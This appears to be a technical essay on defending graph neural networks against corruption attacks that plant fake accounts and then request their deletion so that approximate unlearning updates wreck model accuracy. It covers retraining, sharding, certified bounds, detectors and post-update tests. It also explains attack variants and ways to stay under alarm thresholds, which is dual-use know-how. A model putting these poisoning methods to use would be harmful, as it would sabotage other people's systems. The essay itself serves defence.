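Even if the strictest reading is correct and the owner must remove a deleted user's influence from the weights, the GDPR prescribes no method for doing so. The owner must erase the data without undue delay and tell the person within one month what it has done. It can extend the one-month deadline by two more months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it must explain the delay within the first month.

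Some companies already work on roughly this schedule. Lubitzsch and colleagues interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommender systems have millions of users. The leaders said that deletion requests affect their models only after weekly or monthly retraining, which can take up to a day. With weekly retraining, a request would wait at most about eight days. A request that just missed a monthly run could wait 32 days, so the owner would have to retrain slightly more often or justify an extension.

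The practices companies described in the interviews might not satisfy a regulator. "Without undue delay" also means that the month is a maximum. A regulator might object to a wait of several weeks if the owner could have removed the data in seconds, which is how quickly Lubitzsch and colleagues think unlearning should work. The owner could reasonably answer that an approximate update with no guarantee may leave some of the data's influence in place, whereas retraining removes it by definition.

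Delaying deletion requests helps only if the owner then retrains the model. Processing a month of requests in one approximate update could make the attack easier, because the update would include most or all of the attacker's account closures even if they were spread over several weeks.

The legal deadline therefore puts pressure mainly on owners who cannot retrain within one to three months, either because retraining costs too much or because they no longer have the training data.

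### Requests that look ordinary

The more cautious version of Zhang and colleagues' premise is easier to defend. A hostile deletion request can look just like an honest one, and an owner who cannot tell them apart has little use for a right to refuse abusive requests.

Suppose a network receives 10,000 deletion requests in a month, of which 135 come from an attacker. A filter that catches 90% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones would stop about 121 hostile requests and 197 honest ones, so more than 60% of the refused requests would be honest. Fines for violating people's rights under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that refused to let its users leave would also soon have a bad reputation.

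Most platforms also let people delete their accounts whether or not a law requires it. Since 2022, Apple has required apps in its store that let people create an account to let them delete it in the app. Users don't give legal grounds for the deletion, so the company has none to review. But these rules cover the account and its data, and a platform can offer instant account deletion while updating its model only once a week.

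An owner who suspects that a deletion request is part of the corruption attack can delete the accounts, leave the weights unchanged for the moment, and let the next retraining remove their influence. This is better than refusing, which would leave the planted nodes in the graph, where a later deletion could still trigger the damage. With camouflaged poisoning, retraining without the camouflage activates the remaining poison, so an owner who suspects it has a much stronger reason to refuse, or to look for the poison before training again.

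## Retraining, sharding and certified bounds as defences

An owner who retrains from scratch after a deletion request never runs the update that the corruption attack exploits. The attacker adds the nodes $\Delta V$ to the original graph $G$, which gives $\tilde G$. Once the owner deletes those nodes and all their links, only $G$ is left:

$$\tilde G \setminus \Delta V = G, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{Train}(\tilde G \setminus \Delta V) = \text{Train}(G)$$

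The second equality is between probability distributions, because training starts from random weights. $G$ contains nothing the attacker chose, so the planted nodes' features, links and labels cannot affect the retrained model.

Zhang and colleagues did not run this test, but the accuracy of their clean models indicates what the result would be. In the GIF experiments, it was between 73.6% and 85.0% on the three citation networks.

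### When retraining leaves something behind

The argument requires the owner to delete the planted nodes completely. If the owner removed only their labels, as in Jain and colleagues' formal definition, the planted features would still affect the neighbours' predictions.

Training must also start from fresh weights. To save compute, *IDEA* (2024), which introduced the method of that name, continues training the existing model on the reduced data and uses the result as its retrained baseline. With a convex loss, both methods reach the same minimum. A GNN with several layers can reach a different minimum, and the planted nodes may have influenced which one. Continued training is probably still much safer than GIF or gradient ascent, because it neither raises the loss on the planted nodes nor divides by a small curvature, but the equality above does not apply to it.

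Retraining also gives incomplete protection if some of the planted nodes stay. If an attacker plants 135 accounts and closes only 100, the retrained model still learns from the other 35, which is ordinary poisoning. With the nodes from the experiments, the harm would probably be small, since all 135 together lowered the Cora model's score by only 3.4 points. But an attacker who expects retraining can design the accounts for it. In camouflaged poisoning, the attacker closes only the accounts that hide the effect of the others, so the harm appears once the model is retrained.

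### Seconds on small graphs

Jain and colleagues timed retraining and unlearning on a graphics card with 40 GB of memory. The table gives the total time, including preparation, and peak memory in megabytes.

| Graph | Retraining | GIF | ETR | GraphEraser | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.65 s, 39 MB | 0.39 s, 89 MB | 1.65 s, 106 MB | 22.9 s, 98 MB | 77.7 s, 127 MB |
| Photo | 0.90 s, 151 MB | 0.37 s, 551 MB | 2.02 s, 456 MB | 30.0 s, 317 MB | 919 s, 815 MB |
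| ogbn-arxiv | 9.90 s, 1,290 MB | 4.79 s, 7,940 MB | 10.81 s, 2,406 MB | 116 s, 2,125 MB | out of memory |
| Reddit | 96.73 s, 2,861 MB | out of memory | 54.86 s, 1,539 MB | over 24 hours | out of memory |

GIF is a quarter of a second faster than retraining on Cora and about five seconds faster on ogbn-arxiv, where it needs six times as much memory. It does not run on Reddit, where saving time would matter more. GIF computes gradients and curvature over the whole graph, and Jain and colleagues expect that splitting this calculation would make it less accurate.

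ETR was the only method faster than retraining on Reddit, and it used about half the memory. The one other method that finished, Cognac, took 197 seconds and about 14,500 MB. On ogbn-arxiv, however, ETR gave the same label as the retrained model for only 83% of the test nodes. Zhang and colleagues did not attack ETR, so nobody knows whether planted nodes could corrupt its update too.

Results for edge deletion are similar. In *Lethe*, most unlearning methods took about as long as retraining on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. They typically saved less than a second, which could come from differences in hardware or software startup time.

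Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), who introduced CEU in *Certified Edge Unlearning for Graph Neural Networks*, report a better result, with speedups of up to five times on nonlinear GNNs. However, if retraining takes five seconds, a speedup of that size saves at most four.

These timings do not include Flickr, the attack's fourth test graph, but it has about 900,000 edges, fewer than ogbn-arxiv, so retraining on it should also take seconds. On every graph where the attack succeeded, the owner could therefore have retrained a clean model almost immediately and had no good reason to run the vulnerable update.

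A fast update could be very useful to the owner of a much larger graph. Retraining on Reddit took 97 seconds for about 115 million edges. If time grows in proportion to the number of edges, a graph with 100 billion edges would take about 23 hours on the same card, and the graph would not fit in the card's memory. Commercial models may also have more layers and features than the benchmark's GCN.

It is unknown whether that owner would be vulnerable. The largest graph the attack was tested on had 89,000 nodes, and GIF already failed on one with 233,000. An owner of a much larger graph would need a different unlearning method, or at least a different implementation, and existing experiments cover neither.

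### Letting requests wait for one retraining

A single retraining can handle any number of deletion requests. If 10,000 users of a network the size of Reddit left in one month, retraining after each departure would take about 11 days of computing, while retraining once at the end of the month would take a minute and a half. When the owner retrains on a fixed schedule, the computing time depends on that schedule, so an attacker cannot increase it by sending more requests.

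The owner can delete each account from the database and the graph immediately, but leave the model's weights unchanged until the next scheduled retraining. Legal deadlines usually leave time for this. Collecting requests into a batch protects the model only if retraining follows. Wu, Shen and colleagues also assume that the owner batches requests, but they then process the batch with an approximate update.

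Until it is retrained, the model makes predictions on the smaller graph with weights trained partly on the planted nodes. Zhang and colleagues did not measure its accuracy in that state. UtU, which also leaves the weights unchanged, scored about two points below retraining in Ding and colleagues' test of ordinary deletions on Cora. The gap might be larger or smaller with planted nodes, but leaving the weights unchanged avoids the large update that causes the collapse.

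An attacker could spread the closures over several months, so that some planted nodes are present at each retraining. This would gain the attacker little if the nodes were designed for the corruption attack. Each new model is trained from scratch on the remaining accounts, so earlier deletions have no lasting effect on it.

### Retraining only some shards

Sharding is meant to save computation by retraining only the models whose shards contained deleted nodes. They go through ordinary training, so the corruption attack again has no approximate update to exploit.

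The saving disappears when the deleted nodes are in many different shards. If $r$ deleted nodes fall at random into $m$ shards of equal size, the expected share of shards to retrain is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{r}$$

With 20 shards, one deletion affects 5% of them, ten affect about 40%, and 100 affect more than 99%. An attacker who can influence which shards their accounts end up in needs to delete only 20, one per shard, to force a full retraining. Attackers have some influence because GraphEraser places a node according to its neighbours, and they choose whom their accounts befriend.

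An attacker might also do damage through the split itself. If 100 planted accounts link mainly to each other, GraphEraser may put most of them in one of Cora's 109-node shards and send real users elsewhere. When the accounts are deleted, that shard's model has almost no data to learn from, because the owner keeps the old split and the real users stay in other shards. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the other 19 models would limit the damage, but the effect of the planted accounts can last until the owner splits the graph again.

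Running time is a bigger obstacle. On Cora, GraphEraser took 35 times as long as retraining a single GCN, and GUIDE took about 120 times as long. An owner who keeps the split does not have to prepare it again for every request, but even excluding preparation, Jain and colleagues measured 12.5 seconds for GraphEraser on Cora and 0.38 seconds for retraining. A request that affects only one shard would take less time, but retraining on small graphs is already so fast that sharding can save little.

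The models also lose the links between shards. In the same benchmark, GraphEraser was three points less accurate than the retrained GCN on Cora. On Photo, GraphEraser was one point less accurate than the retrained GCN, and GUIDE was eight points less accurate. Accuracy is lower from the start, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

### How a certificate limits the damage

A certificate with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ guarantees that no set of weights is much more likely after unlearning than after retraining. This includes the set of all weights that make a model inaccurate, so a guarantee designed for privacy also limits sabotage. Write $\text{err}$ for the share of test nodes that a model gets wrong. Applying the definition to every possible level of error gives

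$$\mathbb{E}[\text{err}_{\text{un}}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{err}_{\text{retrain}}] + \delta$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random elements of training and unlearning. Suppose the retrained model is wrong on 19% of nodes and $\delta$ is negligible. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the unlearned model's average error cannot exceed 21%. With $\varepsilon = 1$ it could reach 52%, so a valid certificate can still permit a serious attack if $\varepsilon$ is large. The limit applies to every request the proof covers, including one that an attacker has designed.

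CEU shows how such a proof works. Wu, Shen and colleagues first train the model on a modified loss:

$$L_b(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + b^{\top}\theta$$

The second term penalises large weights. The third adds noise through $b$, a list of random numbers with a typical size of $\sigma$. When a request arrives, CEU corrects the weights with an influence estimate.

The estimate is not perfect, so at the new weights the slope of the loss on the reduced graph is not quite zero. Call this leftover slope $r$, and write $L'$ for the unmodified loss on the reduced graph. Then

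$$\nabla L'(\theta_{\text{un}}) + \lambda\theta_{\text{un}} + b = r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \nabla L'(\theta_{\text{un}}) + \lambda\theta_{\text{un}} + (b - r) = 0$$

The second form shows that the loss has zero slope at $\theta_{\text{un}}$ if the noise is $b - r$ instead of $b$. If the loss has only one minimum, retraining with noise $b - r$ would have produced exactly $\theta_{\text{un}}$. When $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, an observer is unlikely to be able to tell $b - r$ from $b$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, a standard formula sets $\sigma$ at about 4.4 times the maximum length of $r$.

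The owner therefore needs an upper limit on $r$. If the curvature changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, an influence step of length $d$ that uses the exact curvature of the retained loss leaves

$$\lVert r\rVert \le \frac{M d^2}{2}$$

In the earlier one-parameter example, the retained loss is $\log\cosh(t)$ and $M$ is about 0.77. When the deleted data held $t$ at 0.5, the step was 0.59 long, so the limit on $r$ is 0.13. The true value is 0.09. When the deleted data held $t$ at 2, the step was 13.6 long, so the limit is about 72. An owner who allows $r$ to be at most 0.2 would accept the first update, reject the second, and retrain.

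If the certificate is valid, a request that would have ruined the model only forces the owner to retrain. The attacker can still force extra computation, as in the attack by Marchant and colleagues, but cannot push the model's expected error above the limit.

### Why CEU still failed on Pubmed

Yet CEU, a certified method, had one of the largest drops in accuracy in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues report that its accuracy on Pubmed fell from 0.810 to 0.215 after the owner unlearned the optimised nodes. The clean CEU model had an error rate of 19.2%, and the attacked one had 78.5%, about 4.1 times as high. If the clean model stands in for the retrained one, the inequality above would require $\varepsilon$ to be at least 1.4, so any stricter guarantee did not hold.

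The collapse does not contradict CEU's theorem, which Wu, Shen and colleagues prove only for a strongly convex loss, meaning one whose curvature stays above some positive number everywhere. The attacked model was a two-layer GCN, whose loss is not convex, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The smallest two-layer network shows why. It has one weight per layer and multiplies its input by both. If the input and the correct output are both 1, the weights 2 and 0.5 give the correct output in either order. Halfway between these two settings, both weights are 1.25, the output is 1.56, and the squared error is 0.32. A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

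A stronger penalty on large weights cannot make the proof valid without making the model useless. In a two-layer GCN without constant terms, setting all weights to zero makes the outputs zero, and they stay zero if only one layer then changes. If both layers change, the outputs grow only with the square of the distance from zero, so the loss has zero gradient at the all-zero point, as does the penalty. Any point where a convex loss has zero gradient is a minimum, so a penalty strong enough to make the loss convex would make the all-zero model the best one. That model gives every class the same probability. The noise term is linear, so it does not affect convexity.

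Two steps of the argument fail without convexity. A slope of zero no longer identifies the retrained model, because the loss can have many minima and other points with zero slope. The influence step also becomes unreliable, because the curvature can be negative in some directions or too close to zero to divide by sensibly.

Wu, Shen and colleagues handle negative curvature by adding a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. They set the damping equal to the penalty rate $\lambda$ and report that this works well in practice, but damping does not restore the proof. It can even lengthen a step. If the curvature in one direction is −0.05 and the damping is 0.06, the sum is 0.01, so the update multiplies the gradient in that direction by 100.

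The theorem also did not cover the attacker's type of request. *IDEA* notes that CEU supports only edge deletion, whereas the attacker asks the owner to delete nodes. CEU's formulas keep a loss term for every node in the original graph. If the owner used CEU to remove the planted nodes' edges, those nodes would remain as labelled training examples, so CEU's target would not be the clean model.

It is unclear which of these failures caused the collapse. Lack of convexity alone does not make an update harmful, and even random planted nodes made CEU's update unstable on Pubmed. An experiment that recorded the damping, the curvature and the length of each step could identify the cause.

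Wu, Shen and colleagues support CEU's use on nonlinear GNNs with experiments instead of a proof. The unlearned model's accuracy stayed close to that of the retrained model, and attacks that try to infer the deleted edges did about as well against both. These results are useful evidence about the requests tested, but a certificate is supposed to cover untested requests too. The problem also arises outside graphs. Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, object that provable guarantees in unlearning generally depend on impractical assumptions, including convexity and limits on how fast the curvature changes.

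### The price of a valid guarantee

An owner who wants a proof that applies to their model can switch to a linear GNN such as SGC, for which Chien and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers node deletion. *Lethe* reports that, before any deletion, the version of SGC used in their method was 87.3% accurate on Photo, compared with 91.0% for a GCN. The accuracies were 75.6% and 79.7% on Computers, and 71.0% and 82.5% on DBLP. For some owners, permanently losing 3.7 to 11.5 percentage points of accuracy would be worse than the risk of an attack.

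Zhang and colleagues found SGC, a linear model, about as vulnerable as the GCN, so linearity alone is not a defence. A valid limit on the error would protect the owner if combined with a rule to retrain whenever a request exceeds it. Nobody appears to have tested the attack against a method that enforces such a rule.

Certified unlearning is possible on large graphs. *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning* (2024) introduced ScaleGUN and tested it on ogbn-papers100M, a citation network with about 111 million papers. The researchers added 10,000 misleading edges between papers with different labels, then removed them in batches of 2,000. These edges do harm while they are present, so the test does not show how ScaleGUN would handle nodes that do harm when the owner unlearns them. ScaleGUN's performance also seems to depend on the kind of graph. Jain and colleagues found large drops in accuracy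 on Amazon-Ratings and Roman-Empire, where linked nodes often have different labels, while Chien and colleagues' method stayed comparatively stable on both.

Noise can reduce accuracy too, and the loss grows with the error that the noise has to hide. The limit on $r$ increases with the square of the step's length, so doubling the longest step that the guarantee covers requires four times as much noise. CEU adds its noise during the original training, so the model is less accurate even before the first request. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the clean CEU models scored one to three points below the clean GIF models on the three citation networks. The noise may be one reason, although the two programs could also differ in how they train a GCN.

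IDEA adds its noise after the update. It uses the same kind of influence estimate as GIF, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much the noise degrades the model. On ogbn-arxiv, Jain and colleagues measured accuracies of 0.56 for IDEA, 0.59 for GIF and 0.60 for retraining. IDEA agreed with the retrained model on 76% of the test nodes and GIF on 85%. On Cora, the difference in accuracy was only one point.

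These figures come from GCNs. With GIN on Cora, the two methods had identical accuracy and the same distance from the retrained model's outputs, which would be very unlikely if IDEA had added substantial noise. The benchmark may therefore have used different noise levels for different architectures, or none for some. Measuring the effect of the noise properly would require running one method on one model, varying only the noise, and reporting the value of $\varepsilon$ that each level gives.

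## Screening nodes, checking updates and repairing the model

An owner whose graph model takes too long to retrain may keep using approximate unlearning. They can try to keep planted nodes out of the training data, block suspicious requests, limit how much the correction changes the weights, and test the corrected model before use. Zhang and colleagues list a discussion of practical defences among their contributions, but the first version of their paper tests none. The case for most of these measures therefore rests on reasoning about how the attack works or on experiments with images.

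### Before training

The attack works only if the owner trains on the planted nodes. The owner can leave a suspicious account out of training without closing it, and a wrongly suspected user won't notice. A filter on training data can therefore be much stricter than one that bans accounts or refuses requests. When Jain and colleagues removed a random 10% of Cora's training nodes, the retrained model lost only one point of accuracy.

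*GraphMU* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the BWGNN detector to find injected nodes. BWGNN measures how sharply features change between a node and those around it, and a small network turns these measurements into a probability that the node is abnormal. *GraphMU* finds suspicious links using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two nodes share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two papers with 20 words each, 10 of them in common, score 10/30, or 0.33.

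These detectors were chosen for ordinary poisoning, and Zhang and colleagues did not test them on the nodes they planted. The nodes they used against GIF began as copies of real ones, which may make them hard to spot. An attacker could also add a term to the attack objective that penalizes nodes for looking unusual.

A simpler safeguard, which might be harder to evade, is for the owner to compute the features directly from the text of each post. This rules out the in-between values that the attack gives to Cora's word features.

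Keeping self-declared labels out of training should weaken the attack considerably. The planted nodes then have no loss of their own, so training brings the gradient of the retained nodes' loss to zero. Under the one-step formula, gradient ascent would then leave the weights unchanged. GIF would still make a correction, because deleting the planted nodes changes their neighbours' predictions. This defence follows from the equations, but it leaves nothing to train on if users' own statements are the only labels available. A compromise is to use a declared interest only after the user's behaviour has confirmed it for some months.

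The owner can also give new accounts less weight in the loss. In the earlier example, 20 sports fans and one fake account have identical features, and the fake account contributes a gradient of 0.95. If its loss is multiplied by 0.1, the trained model predicts sport with probability 20/20.1, and its weighted gradient falls to about 0.10. A gradient ascent step would be about a tenth as long, provided the update uses the same reduced weight.

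With GIF, the reduced weight would achieve nothing in this example. If the fake account's weight is $w$, its gradient and the total curvature are both

$$\frac{20\,w}{20+w}$$

The model has become more confident about the real users, which lowers the curvature as much as the gradient. GIF divides the gradient by the curvature, so its correction has the same length whatever $w$ is. A penalty on large weights limits the fall in curvature, so the measure should work better in a model trained with one.

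### When a request arrives

Before unlearning anything, the owner should check that it was in the training data. This is harder with images than with graphs, because an honest user may submit a recompressed copy.

Huang and colleagues tested six filters that measure how far a submitted image is from the stored ones. One compares pixels, four compare hashes (short codes computed from the image), and one, LPIPS, is a learned measure of visual similarity. They imitated honest requests by re-saving the original images as JPEG files. They scored each filter by its AUC, which here is the probability that it places an attacker's image farther from the original than an honest copy is.

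When the attacker could change the images freely, most filters scored above 0.7. When the attacker kept the changes small, the scores often fell well below 0.5, meaning the altered images were closer to the originals than the honest copies. LPIPS was highly effective against large changes but was the weakest filter against small ones. A strict threshold would therefore reject honest users before it rejected the attacker.

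Looking up the stored record avoids this problem but does not stop planted nodes. Arazzi and colleagues, who introduced UNCLEAN, believe, but do not prove, that no defence can fully prevent an attack whose deletion requests contain only unaltered data. The claim is plausible for a filter that examines one record at a time, because the record contains nothing false. But an owner can also compare requests with each other and examine how the update changes the model.

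Arazzi and colleagues tested three defences that look for backdoors during training. Neural Cleanse and Cognitive Distillation made little difference in most cases. The third, I-BAU, searches for small input changes that affect the model too strongly and trains the model to resist them. It was the only one that weakened the attack on all four image datasets, reducing the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 59.4%. The corruption attack has no trigger for these defences to find, so there is little reason to expect them to stop it.

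Looking for groups of accounts is more promising. Suppose 10,000 users leave in a month, and their joining dates are spread evenly over five years. About 38 of them would have joined in any given week, with ordinary variation of about six either way. If 135 planted accounts created in a single week also left, that week's count would rise to about 173. An attacker who created the accounts over a year would add only two or three to each week's count, too few to notice, but would have to plan much further ahead.

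Real departures are less even, because many people leave soon after joining and an advertising campaign can bring in many short-lived accounts at once. The owner would need to compare each week's departures with past ones, and could also check whether the accounts share devices, addresses or friends. After an alarm, the owner can still delete the accounts and retrain, so a false alarm uses extra computing time but harms no user. Zhang and colleagues' experiments contain no account histories, so they don't show how well this would work.

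### Limiting the correction

Some unlearning methods already penalise any change in the model's predictions on the retained data. Even with this penalty, the attack by Huang and colleagues lowered accuracy by 94 to 97 points in the worst cases on ImageNet, a much larger image collection than CIFAR-10. Like the retention term, the penalty has zero gradient at the old weights, so it does not limit the first step.

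Keeping the unlearning method secret did not help either. When Huang and colleagues designed 20 images against one variant of gradient ascent and the owner used another, accuracy still fell by 91 to 94 points. The variants take almost the same first step, so the result is weak evidence that such images would also work against a very different method.

A fixed cap on the length of the correction applies from the first step. In the one-parameter example, the influence estimate moved $t$ by 13.6 when the correct distance was 2. A cap of 3 would have stopped $t$ at −1, reducing the retained loss from 1.3 to 0.43, but a cap of 5 would have let it reach −3, raising the loss to 2.3.

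The owner does not know how far a correction should move the weights, but can measure how far ordinary requests of the same size move them and set the cap slightly higher. A correction that reaches the cap has probably gone wrong, so the owner should retrain instead of accepting the shortened correction. Even a correction below the cap can do damage if it moves the weights in a direction where the loss curves sharply.

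In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) give some evidence from images. They used influence functions to unlearn a random 5% of CIFAR-10 from a model with 95% accuracy. The maximum norm setting appears to limit the size of each correction. Lowering it from 3 to 2 and then to 1, with the other listed settings unchanged, raised the accuracy after unlearning from 27% to 76% and then 88%. At 0.5 the accuracy fell back to 77%, so the best limit is hard to predict. The collapse at the higher limits is more worrying because it happened without an attacker.

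The owner can also process a large request in parts and recompute the curvature after each one. In the one-parameter example, removing the deleted term in ten equal parts moves $t$ from 2 to 0.64, then to 0.49, and eventually to −0.33, whereas removing it all at once put $t$ at −11.6. The first small step takes $t$ out of the flat region where the estimate fails. Nobody has shown that this works for a GNN with thousands of weights, and it takes longer. On Cora, ten runs of GIF would take about 4 seconds by Jain and colleagues' timings, six times as long as retraining.

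### Testing the corrected model before release

The owner can apply the correction to a copy of the model and compare the copy with the original before putting it into use. This comparison requires trusted nodes, which have verified labels and which the owner does not use for training. If the copy does much worse on these nodes, the owner discards it, goes back to the old weights, and retrains.

Zhang and colleagues' results can help a model's owner choose how large a drop in accuracy should trigger an alert. Across their graphs and unlearning methods, the attack lowered accuracy by 13.1 to 59.6 points on average, while deletions without planted nodes lowered it by at most 6.1. A threshold of 10 points would separate the two sets of averages, though not necessarily every run. Ordinary deletions with GIF lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so an owner who uses GIF could set a lower threshold.

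Suppose an owner runs GIF every night, has 1,000 trusted nodes, and retrains if accuracy on them falls by more than 3 points. An ordinary correction changes whether the model is right on 60 of these nodes, and lowers accuracy by half a point on average. The net loss averages about 5 nodes, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{60}$, or 7.7. A loss of more than 30 nodes, enough to trigger retraining, would happen by chance about once in five years.

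With only 271 trusted nodes, the size of Cora's test set, the same rule would give about 14 false alarms a year, each requiring a retraining. The real number would probably be higher in both cases, because some honest users' departures, such as that of a very well-connected user, change the model more than others.

This rule would almost certainly have caught the attack on GIF. Even on Cora, the citation network where the attack was weakest, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, or about 206 of the 1,000 nodes.

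An attacker could try to stay below the threshold by closing just enough accounts each night for the model to lose 2 points. After ten nights, the model would have lost 20 points without setting off an alarm. To prevent this, the owner can also compare each night's model with the last fully retrained one, and retrain when the total drop exceeds 5 points. The gradual attack would then set off the alarm on the third night, when the drop reaches 6 points.

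The extra rule would also make the owner retrain about every 11 nights even without an attack, because ordinary corrections lose half a point each. An attacker who knows the rule can still cause a loss of up to 5 points between retrainings. It is unclear how much damage small groups of planted nodes could do, since Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to be deleted all at once.

An overall average can hide damage to a small class. If 20 of the 1,000 trusted nodes belong to one class and the model starts getting all of them wrong, accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points. Testing each class separately would reveal this but cause more false alarms. The trusted nodes should also be a random sample that the owner keeps secret, because an attacker who knew which nodes they were could target others.

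A correction that changed nothing would also pass the test, so passing does not mean that the model has forgotten anything. If the owner goes back to the old weights, the model will still reflect the deleted data until retraining is finished. Legal deadlines usually leave time for retraining, but the owner must then delete every copy of the old weights.

### Healing a model with spare data

Jasiorski and colleagues propose a repair they call healing. The owner keeps a reserve of records that were not used to train the model. When someone has a record deleted, the owner unlearns it, picks the most similar record in the reserve, and trains the model on that one. In a stricter version, the owner finds a "twin" for each important record in advance.

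To test this, they set aside 30% of each image collection as the reserve. They unlearned 25 images from one class, using either influence functions or Fisher unlearning, which adds noise to the weights. They then trained the damaged model further on the remaining images, with or without twins, for about half as long as the original training. They also ran a harder test with 25 images chosen by how badly the model scored them. The table gives the accuracy in percent, and its last column shows the best result from further training with or without twins, except in the harder test, where it shows the best result with twins.

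| Test | Retrained model | After unlearning | After healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Fisher | 91.0 | 66.8 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10, influence | 91.0 | 80.3 | 91.2 |
| MNIST digits, influence | 98.9 | 90.2 | 99.0 |
| MNIST digits, influence, harder test | 98.7 | 11.7 | 87.7 |

Most of the recovery seems to come from the further training rather than the twins. In the CIFAR-10 test with influence functions, the remaining images alone gave the best result. In the harder test, adding randomly chosen images instead of twins raised accuracy to 92.7%, five points higher than with the best set of twins.

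Holding back the reserve also lowers accuracy before anyone asks for a deletion. The CIFAR-10 model trained without it was 91.5% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the model trained on all the images. Jasiorski and colleagues also acknowledge that training on a twin puts back some of what unlearning removed, because the twin resembles the deleted record.

They did not test healing on graphs, where a spare user cannot simply take over the friendships of someone who has left. Further training on the remaining nodes should still help after a corruption attack, because those nodes are clean. But if this training takes half as long as training from scratch, the owner gains little over retraining and loses the assurance that none of the attack's effects remain.

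### Cognac and GraphMU

Cognac is meant to remove the effect of all the harmful data in a graph when the owner has found only some of it. It alternates between unlearning the labels of the known bad nodes and correcting their neighbours.

To find the neighbours most affected, Cognac flips the bad nodes' features, so that each 0 becomes 1 and each 1 becomes 0. It runs the model on both versions and selects the nearby nodes whose outputs change most. It then adjusts the weights to lower

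$$-\log s(z_v^{\top} z_p) - \log s(-z_v^{\top} z_n)$$

where $z_v$, $z_p$ and $z_n$ are the vectors of an affected node, one of its other neighbours, and a bad node, and $s$ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the affected node becomes more similar to its ordinary neighbour and less similar to the bad node.

The other part of Cognac raises the loss on the bad nodes' labels and lowers it on all the remaining nodes. It uses a separate learning rate for each step, and usually works best when the rate for raising the loss is the lower of the two.

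*A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* reports tests in which the researchers swapped labels between two classes or added false links between them. The table gives percent accuracy on those two classes from a test of each part of the method. CS is the network of computer scientists linked by co-authored papers.

| Model | CS | Cora |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged model | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| Correcting neighbours only | 47.2 | 42.1 |
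| Unlearning labels only | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| Cognac | 79.3 | 75.5 |
| Trained on corrected data | 90.1 | 71.1 |

Correcting neighbours had almost no effect by itself, and made results worse on Cora, but it added 12 to 16 points when combined with unlearning the labels. Cognac also lowered accuracy on the other classes, by 7.5 points on CS and 4 on Cora.

Cognac still recovered most of the lost accuracy when the owner knew only 5% of the manipulated data. On ogbn-arxiv, it beat retraining without the known manipulated data by more than 10 points, because the retrained model learned from the bad data that remained. GIF, MEGU and UtU failed to repair the affected classes even with a complete list of the manipulated data. Kolipaka and colleagues caution that Cognac assumes linked nodes are usually alike and has no guarantee against other attacks.

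These results do not show that Cognac would undo a corruption attack. In Cognac's tests, the harm came from bad data that the model had learned, whereas in a corruption attack it comes from the update that removes the planted data. Running Cognac on the planted nodes would raise the loss on their labels again, which is the operation that Zhang and colleagues designed those nodes to exploit. Its steps on the remaining nodes might repair the model anyway, but the published experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

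GraphMU, by Wu, Cao and colleagues, repairs a poisoned model without raising the loss. It locates the suspicious nodes or links, builds small graphs from the surrounding data, leaving them out, and trains the model further on these clean graphs. It can use a complete list of the manipulated data, an estimate of how much there is, or only the detectors' results. Wu, Cao and colleagues tested it against ordinary poisoning on four citation networks.

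An owner could remove planted nodes with GraphMU instead of GIF, which should be safer because GraphMU uses only ordinary training on clean data. GraphMU is less suited to repairing a model that GIF has already ruined, because the damage can affect predictions throughout the graph and GraphMU trains only on the areas around the planted nodes. If the owner has kept the old weights, restoring them and retraining is simpler than either repair.
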